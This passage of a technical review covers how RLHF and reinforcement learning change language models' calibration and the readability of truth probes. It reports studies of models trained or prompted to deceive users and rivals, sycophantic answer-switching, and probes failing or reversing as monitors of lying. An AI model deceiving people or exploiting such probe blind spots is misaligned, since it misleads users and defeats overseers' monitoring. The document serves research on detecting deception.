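Part of the change is a lower threshold, as in the second row of the invented example. If the assistant's evidence for a feature follows two normal curves of equal width, one for present features and one for absent ones, the percentages give a d′ of 2.34 before RLHF and 1.55 after it. If d′ had stayed at 2.34, a model that claimed 97.8% of the present features would have claimed about 37% of the absent ones, but the actual figure was 68%. By this estimate, the model claimed features more readily after RLHF, and its claims also depended less on whether the product had the feature. In Llama 2 7B, d′ also fell by about a third, from 1.61 to 1.05.

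Both models are small and were tested on the kind of conversation they were trained on. The effect was much weaker in other kinds of conversation. In Llama 3 8B, the rates of four kinds of misleading language rose by 27 to 58 points on the shopping task, but by only 8 to 10 points across 2,400 scenarios with 100 other assistant roles, such as financial adviser or car salesperson.

The study also reports an index of 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.952 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 means total indifference to truth. These scores may overstate the models' indifference, because the test used only scenarios in which the prompt stated a drawback, such as a fund's high risks, and measured whether the assistant disclosed it. A model that reads the prompt correctly should believe the drawback is real every time. If its beliefs hardly vary, they can't correlate with what it says, so even a fairly honest model could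 score close to 1.

### Whether the belief estimate moved too

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF left the models' beliefs mostly intact but weakened their commitment to reporting them. As evidence, they show that the trained models often claimed a feature even when they gave it a low probability. The association between the claims and the assistant's table also weakened, with Cramér's V falling from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure does not use the belief question, so the claims drifted away from the facts whether or not the beliefs changed.

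But it can't show that the beliefs stayed accurate. The estimate of p after RLHF comes from the trained model, and a model that has learned to tell customers what they want to hear may also lean towards "yes" when a researcher asks. If so, the index could rise partly because p had become a worse measure of belief. The belief question also allows only yes or no, although neither is right when the table leaves out the feature, while the judge of the claims had a third option.

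The researchers know what each table contained, so they could check this directly by comparing how well p separates present from absent features before and after RLHF, or by comparing the trained model's claims with the starting model's beliefs. A probe would also help, although truth probes detect sycophancy less well in chat models than in base models. Bottman and Oblomkov's probes still worked after honesty collapsed, but that study used logic problems and a reward from a checker.

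### Calibration in the early models

Calibration is a second way to see how post-training changes a model's estimates. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure calibration error, researchers usually group answers by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size.

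A model can be poorly calibrated without having lost information. If it raised every 60% confidence to 90% and every 70% to 95%, its calibration would be poor, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones would not change.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The larger pretrained models were better calibrated in almost all cases, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Worked examples improved calibration, while replacing one option with "none of the above" made it considerably worse.

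Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that dividing the logits by the same "temperature" of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This turns a 98% preference between two answers into about 83%. It never changes which answer the model ranks highest, so most of the damage was to the scale of the probabilities. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

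OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also documented a loss of calibration after RLHF. Few developers have reported calibration since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed nine newer model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none that reported it.

Newer models can still be better calibrated than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. Among answers to which each model assigned an average probability of about 0.96, GPT-4's were correct 93% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55%. The two models differ in much more than size, so this is weak evidence for an effect of scale.

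### Why pretraining calibrates meanings

When a model writes its own answer, it can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of one string is a poor measure of confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

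Pretraining doesn't explicitly reward calibration of this kind, but they argue that it should appear anyway. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the text that actually came next. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives its favourite meaning 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the choice of meaning is then

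−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowers its favourite to 60% and scales up the rest, this becomes

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore both raise the model's training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. The rest of their argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. They assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn, and that this adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

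Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Say the favourite answer is right 60% of the time, the only alternative is right 40% of the time, and a right answer earns 1. If the model gives its favourite with probability c, the average reward is

0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c

This is highest at c = 1, so the reward pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect but does not restore calibration. The same reasoning applies to approval if judges like one answer more often than the other. Approval can also reward confidence directly, since reward models trained on human preferences often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not they are right.

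### Testing the theory on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, with models from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or in a full sentence, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

The researchers tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT minimizes cross-entropy, as pretraining does. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

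Like preference training, written reasoning disturbed calibration. It did so even in base models, which often can't predict their final answer from a mathematics problem alone. On GSM8K these models were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

Among base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated, and even models with 1B parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters. Their result may reflect small models' difficulty with using lettered options, as Hu and Frank's work on task demands would suggest.

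A calibrated model can also answer few questions correctly, as long as it gives its answers low probabilities. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly in writing.

### Overconfidence and model size

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It tests the post-trained models with both a plain prompt and the usual chat format, to see how much of the miscalibration comes from the format. The table's middle columns give the calibration error of the output probabilities, and the last column gives the share of wrong answers in the chat format.

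| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat | Wrong answers, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

On average, post-training raised the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format raised it further to 0.22. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%. These models went through several stages of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on human approval.

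After post-training, the larger model in each family has the smaller calibration error, mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. Calibration error from overconfidence is largest when a model is certain of every answer, and it then equals the model's share of wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B has practically reached this limit. As a fraction of the limit, the error barely depends on size: it is 0.54 and 0.53 in the two Llama models, 0.89 and 0.82 in Qwen3, and 1.01 and 0.96 in Gemma 3 (the slight excess over 1 probably comes from the way the study calculates the error).

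Much of the damage to calibration is reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusted the confidence of post-trained models using a base model and no labelled answers. This cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%, and that of a Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), cited by Nakkiran and colleagues, found that chat models' miscalibrated probabilities still predict which answers are correct.

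### Asking a model how sure it is

A model can also state its confidence in words. Tian et al. (2023, cited in Sanz-Guerrero et al.) found that in models trained with human feedback, this stated confidence was better calibrated than the output probabilities. If so, a model with miscalibrated output probabilities may still encode how likely its answers are to be correct.

The 2026 study found no such advantage. It measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigns to "true" when judging an answer, a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The table gives the calibration error averaged over the six pairs of models.

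| Method | Base | Post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made each model rate all four options in turn, three of which were wrong, and this explains part of the disagreement. A model that always replied "85%" would have a calibration error of 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 on this test, close to the 0.61 in the table. If it rated only the options it had chosen, 73% of which were right, the same reply would have an error of 0.12. That is lower than the 0.22 for the output probabilities, even though a constant reply carries no information about which answers are right. To show that stated confidence preserves information that the output probabilities lose, a study would have to report AUROC as well as calibration.

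A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In the chat format, the researchers presented the same option either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own, depending on the method. Their confidence in four options, only one of which could be right, added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be their own and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from the user. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own, by 8 to 22 points.

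Sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, with more confidence in the user's answers. The bias also makes it harder to measure a model's belief by asking for it. If a shopping assistant has just told a customer that a microwave has a quick-start button, it may give that claim a higher probability later in the same conversation than it would in a fresh prompt.

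## How to tell better answers from a less readable internal signal

If the gap narrows after training, either the answers improved or the probe got worse. A worse probe score can mean that the model lost the information or now encodes it differently. Four measurements on the same items can distinguish most of these cases.

### Four scores before and after training

Before training, the researcher scores the model's answers and fits two probes to its hidden states, one linear and one nonlinear (such as a small neural network). After training, the researcher scores the model's new answers, applies the old linear probe unchanged, and fits new probes of both kinds. The items, prompt, layer and number of labels used to train the probes should stay the same throughout.

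The next table shows what the possible outcomes look like, using invented AUROCs. Every row after the first describes a model after training.

| | Answers | Frozen probe | Refit probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Better answers | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Direction moved | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sign reversed | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
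| Information no longer linear | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Information lost or undetectable | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When the direction moves, someone using only the frozen probe would report that the gap had shrunk from 0.28 to 0.13, although neither the answers nor the information changed. The refit probe gives a gap of 0.28 before and after the move. Real training can make several of these changes at once.

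The frozen probe should be judged by AUROC, because training can push every score past the old threshold, as it did in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic experiments.

Information can remain in the hidden state but stop being linear. For example, suppose that two numbers in the hidden state are each +1 or −1, and that a statement is true when they differ. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the two numbers, would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But their product is −1 for every true statement and +1 for every false one, and a small neural network can learn that product.

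The answers also help interpret the last row. If the model's output scores still rank the items well, the last token's final hidden state must still contain the information.

Better answers also need checking, because strict grading can make a change in format look like a change in ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. They counted an answer as strictly correct only if it was right and inside the required tags. Strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.175, and the share of replies with the tags rose from 0.092 to 0.533. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the tags.

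They then added the directions that training had strengthened to the untrained model's hidden states. This alone raised strict accuracy to 0.192 and tag use to 0.600, reproducing most of the apparent improvement. Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the mathematics somewhat, raising accuracy without regard to tags from 0.300 to 0.408. A researcher who wants to know whether answers improved should therefore grade them both with and without requiring the tags.

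### What a moved direction costs a frozen probe

How much a frozen probe suffers depends on how far the direction has turned. Suppose that the average hidden state of true statements lies a distance D from that of false ones, and that individual states scatter around their average with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best linear probe measures along the line between the two averages, and its d′ is D ÷ σ. A frozen probe at an angle θ to that line picks up only D × cos θ of the distance but just as much noise, so

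d′ of the frozen probe = d′ of the refit probe × cos θ

The AUROC is then Φ(d′ ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table starts from a d′ of 3, and the refit probe's d′ stays at 3 in every row.

| Cosine | Angle | d′ of the frozen probe | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 2.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.45 | 63° | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
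| −0.45 | 117° | −1.35 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 180° | −3.00 | 0.02 |

A turn of 26° barely lowers d′, but a turn of about 63° (a cosine of 0.45) removes more than half of it, even though the two groups are exactly as far apart as before.

The same cosine lowers the AUROC less if the groups start further apart. With a starting d′ of 6, a cosine of 0.45 leaves a d′ of 2.7 and an AUROC of 0.97.

Noise in real models is also much larger in some directions than in others. Hidden states in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 numbers, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that the variation in its test data was concentrated in fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes can therefore have very different weights and still give nearly the same scores.

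Suppose one number in the hidden state has a variance of 1 across the test items and another, independent of it, has a variance of only 0.01. Probe A weights them 1 and 2, and probe B weights them 1 and −2. The two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.92 because the second number hardly varies, even though the cosine between the probes is −0.6.

The study therefore weights the cosine by the covariance of the test data, Σ:

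weighted cosine = (wₐᵀ Σ w_b) ÷ √(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ × w_bᵀ Σ w_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the weights of the two probes, and the result is the correlation between their scores on those data. Across pairs of datasets, this correlation predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on the other (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine predicted this much less well (R² = 0.56). With an ordinary cosine of 0.45, a frozen probe may therefore still work or may have failed, and the only way to find out is to run it.

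### Directions that moved while the information stayed

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measures such a turn in Qwen3-0.6B by comparing the base model with a public version that someone else had trained on school mathematics with GRPO. The test used 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, roughly matched for length. At each of the 28 layers in both versions, Nabi subtracted the average hidden state for the factual questions from the average for the mathematics problems.

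The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453. It was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 near layer 15 and then partly recovered. A second set of directions, taken from the weights of trained probes, gave nearly the same average (0.445). Probes fitted separately to the model before and after GRPO both had an AUROC of 1.00.

The new model clearly still encoded the information, but the experiment is weaker evidence about readability than the perfect score suggests. Telling mathematics problems from factual questions is very easy, and even a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.991. Because the refit probe scored 1.00, its margin could have shrunk considerably without changing the score. Nabi also did not apply the old direction to the new model, so we don't know how well a frozen probe would have worked. Finally, the probe detected the type of question,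 and truth may not behave the same way.

Part of the change in direction may also occur because the data only loosely determine the direction. Within the base model alone, the directions found by the two methods had an average cosine of only 0.85, and about 0.73 near layer 15, where both still separated the questions almost perfectly. To judge how much of a change comes from training, one could fit the direction twice in the same model, on different halves of the data, and use the cosine between the two results as the baseline.

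Du, Tang and colleagues used a different method and found a much smaller change. They trained one sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a fixed dictionary, on states pooled from the starting model and its GRPO checkpoints. Each direction therefore means the same thing at every checkpoint. Only about ten directions changed substantially in average strength. The largest shift grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, and the directions that strengthened mostly tracked arithmetic signs, formula delimiters and breaks between steps.

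These results don't necessarily conflict with Nabi's. A cosine compares the two versions' directions for the same distinction, while the dictionary measures how strongly the model uses directions it has kept. The two studies also used different models and training runs. Together, they give us reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always turns directions by 63°.

The clearest evidence that a failed frozen probe can coexist with intact information comes from Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. In small models, probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps of further training, in all three runs. Dingeto then passed the same texts through the old and new versions and fitted an affine map, which predicts each old hidden state from the new one:

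old state ≈ A × new state + b

A is a matrix and b is a vector. With about 7,000 pairs of states, the map fully restored the old probes. It also did so in six comparisons between models trained from different random starting points.

The map is a useful addition to the four scores because it needed no labels. A refit probe is trained on labelled answers and may pick up a shortcut in them. The map uses no answers, so if the old probe works again after the translation, the new model must still encode whatever that probe measured. The information must also be in a form that a linear probe can read, because a linear probe applied after an affine map is itself a linear probe on the new states. The translation will also restore any flaw the old probe had.

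Dingeto restricted the map in various ways to find out how the space had changed. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or shearing the space in 16 to 64 dimensions. The change was therefore only partly a rotation, at least in these models, and stretching can change how much noise lies along a direction as well as where the direction points. Dingeto studied continued training on text, not preference training or RLVR, so the speed of the decline may not carry over to post-training.

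### Averages that move closer together

Training can also bring the two groups of hidden states closer together without changing the direction from one to the other. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with RLVR on four instruction-tuned models, from 1.7B to 8B parameters. They trained each model further on mathematics or programming and looked for side effects on other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

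Across 60 combinations of model and test, SFT shifted the score by 5.0 percentage points on average and RLVR by 1.5. SFT improved scores about as often as it worsened them.

Elcock and colleagues then measured seven concepts in the hidden states: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each, they collected examples with and without the behaviour and computed

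ratio = distance between the group averages after training ÷ distance before

After SFT, the ratio fell below 1 for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but stayed fairly stable for stereotypes and coordination. RLVR left most of the distances nearly unchanged. Penalizing the model for drifting from the starting model's predictions reduced the compression. When a 3B Qwen2.5 learned mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 under a weak penalty and 0.92 under stronger ones.

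For every concept, the ratio correlated significantly with the change in the matching test score, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a smaller distance does not always go with worse behaviour.

Compression does not necessarily make a signal less readable. A probe depends on d′, the distance between the groups divided by the spread within each group, and the compression ratio measures only the change in distance. For example, if d′ is 3 before training and the ratio is 0.87, d′ falls to 2.61 when the spread stays the same, but remains 3 when the spread shrinks by the same factor.

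| Spread within groups after training | d′ | AUROC of a refit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.61 | 0.97 |
| Also 0.87 of its old value | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 of its old value | 3.48 | 0.99 |

Even if the distance shrank while the spread stayed the same, a refit probe would perform almost as well. If the whole space shrinks evenly, the concept stays just as easy to read, and if the spread shrinks faster than the distance, it becomes easier.

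The ratio also doesn't show whether the direction between the averages has changed, because the researchers recompute the averages in the trained model. RLVR could therefore preserve every distance and still rotate the line between the averages, as GRPO apparently did in Nabi's comparison. The finding that RLVR causes less change than SFT fits the small shifts that Du, Tang and colleagues observed, but truth was not one of the seven concepts.

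### An AUROC of zero

An AUROC near 0 means that a truth probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can score this low while the model still encodes the truth.

The study uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with a letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change in every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a particular letter.

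Jayabahu used rewards to train some models to play the game and prompted others to play it. The table gives the AUROC of final-layer truth probes on trials with rivals. One probe was trained only on trials with allies, and the other on trials with both allies and rivals.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe from ally trials | Probe from both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
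| Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

With allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials may have learned either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1. Gemma's AUROC of 0.006 for the truth could equally be reported as 0.994 for the required answer.

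Flipping the probe's sign would correct its scores for rivals but make its scores for allies wrong. Jayabahu had to include labelled lies in the training data to get one direction that works for both, and someone monitoring a model may not have labelled lies. The comparison shows that the truth was readable, but adding the lies also doubled the number of examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

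In the last two rows, the models told every rival the same value, so their answers were unrelated to the truth rather than opposed to it, and the probes mostly kept the right order. Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models also gave one answer to everything, and the frozen probe still worked. Systematic lying, more than unreliable answers, may be what reverses a probe's ranking.

The choice of labels can reverse a probe's ranking even when the model isn't trained further. In one dataset from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the labels count true statements as lies because they break the expectation of dishonesty. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, or 0.72 with its sign flipped.

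Jayabahu's prompts state the secret value, so the probe may have detected a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities under a rule that varied. In an instructed Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. By layer 16, the model had probably not yet combined the information it needed, all of which was in the prompt.

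### When frozen and refit probes disagree

Refitting a probe can itself create differences, even though it seems the safer choice when the representation may have moved. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, keeping the weights the same. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials, whereas a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

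In the most extreme case, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes were 100% accurate on held-out trials with allies, so the usual check would not have revealed a problem with either. Two wordings that produced almost the same rate of lying (80.3% and 80.5%) gave refit probe scores of 0.998 and 0.080.

Frozen probes can fail just as badly. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated values to the version in which the model had to infer the value, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one Gemma model, while refit probes reached 1.000. The procedure therefore needs both frozen and refit probes. It also needs some training items on which the model's answer differs from the truth, because otherwise a refit probe may switch from tracking one to tracking the other without anyone noticing.

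Comparisons between kinds of training need the same care. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu first found an AUROC of 0.000 after reward training and of 0.985 to 0.998 in a model that had only been instructed to deceive. These results don't by themselves show that models hide the truth more deeply when they learn to lie from rewards.

But the instructed model was also worse at the game. It lied to rivals 73.5% of the time and answered allies correctly 90.2% of the time, while the rewarded model followed the rules almost perfectly. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs from the Gemma and Qwen families in which both models played without a mistake. The AUROC was 0.000 in all sixteen models. Three tokens earlier in the prompt, there was a small difference in the opposite direction, with the truth ranking less reversed in the rewarded models.

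Three Llama training runs show why the first comparison was misleading. As the model learned to deceive, the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 even when the model was lying to about half of the rivals. The AUROC collapsed only once the rate of lying was above 90%, sometimes within two checkpoints. A probe in the middle layers stayed at 0.86 or higher throughout. Two training stages that differ in how consistently the model lies can therefore give opposite probe scores even if what the model encodes is the same.

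### Truth probes and sycophantic answers

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that truth probes detect sycophancy less well in chat models. It trained its probes on several kinds of plain statements, such as facts, definitions, logical claims and claims about fiction. In the test, a model first answered a science question, then got the same question from a user with an impressive biography who favoured a particular option. The answer counted as sycophantic if the model switched to the user's choice.

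| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The 70B model's d′ falls by about half, from 0.91 to 0.43. Even in the base models, the probes were too weak to be much use as detectors.

This could be a loss of readability, or the chat model could be drawing finer distinctions. In the 70B chat model, a probe trained on sycophantic answers detected them with an AUROC above 0.95, and a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the information was still present and linearly encoded. But the direction for sycophancy now overlapped less with the direction for other falsehoods. A chat model gets a lot of practice with users' opinions, and it could plausibly learn to represent "I am going along with this person" separately from "this statement is false".

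Some of the sycophantic answers may also not be lies. The users in the test claim to be professors and research scientists, and this may have changed the model's estimate of the right answer. Llama 70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when its first answer was confident or correct, which is consistent with sensible updating. A truth probe should not flag an answer that the model now represents as true. The results were similar when the researchers kept only cases where the first answer was correct, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, since an expert can talk someone out of a correct answer.

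Whatever the reason, readability declined for anyone who monitors a chat model with a probe trained on facts, but this is not evidence that the model lost information. The decline also depends partly on how researchers fit the probe. In two Qwen2.5 models, it appeared only when they penalized large probe weights more strongly.

A direct test would apply the base model's sycophancy probe, unchanged, to the chat model and compare it with a probe refit to the chat model, using the same conversations. If the original probe failed but the refit probe worked as well as the original had in the base model, the direction that encodes sycophancy would have moved. If the refit probe also performed worse, sycophancy itself would have become harder to read.

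### What would count as evidence of loss

A failed frozen probe shows only that the old direction no longer works. If a refit probe fails, the result shows only that a linear classifier trained on that many labels could not recover the information at that layer and token. A researcher still has to rule out the other explanations before arguing that the information is gone.

The researcher should first train the probe on more labels, since the probe for Wu and Wei's smallest model needed thousands of them to get even halfway to its best score. The researcher should then probe the other layers and the tokens of the text itself, and also check the model's own outputs. If the model can still pick the right answer from a list, or give it under a different prompt, the probe has missed something.

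Even when a fact is stored in a model's weights, the hidden states may lack the answer because the question failed to trigger recall. A passage like the ones in Calderon and colleagues' tests might trigger it.

If a nonlinear probe also fails, it becomes more likely that the signal has been lost. If it succeeds, the model may encode the answer in a nonlinear form, or the probe may have learned to work out the answer from the question. In Jayabahu's harder game, a large enough probe might compare the two quantities by itself. A fair control is to train the same probe on the model's input embeddings, or on the hidden states of a network with random weights.

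Dingeto's experiments come closest to showing a real loss of information. In one, training pulled a small model's hidden states towards versions that a second network had reconstructed from written descriptions of them. This removed whatever the descriptions left out. Newly trained probes were less accurate at every strength of the pull, while the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but the probes were linear, so the result shows only that the information became less linearly readable.

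Dingeto's experiment includes a control that most comparisons of post-training lack. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep 64 common words easy to detect, so that a probe could tell from a hidden state whether each word had appeared in the recent text, and then returned it to ordinary text prediction. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes refitted at each point.

| Steps of ordinary training | The 64 chosen words | Other words |
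|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.81 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.80 |

The chosen words became about as hard to detect as in a model that never had the special training (0.77–0.80). The score for the other words hardly changed, so neither a general decline in the hidden states nor a fault in the probes can explain the drop. No affine map could have reversed the drop, because a refit linear probe would already have found anything such a map could recover.

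A similar control would help interpret the losses Laubrock found in refit probes at the last token in four of six model families.
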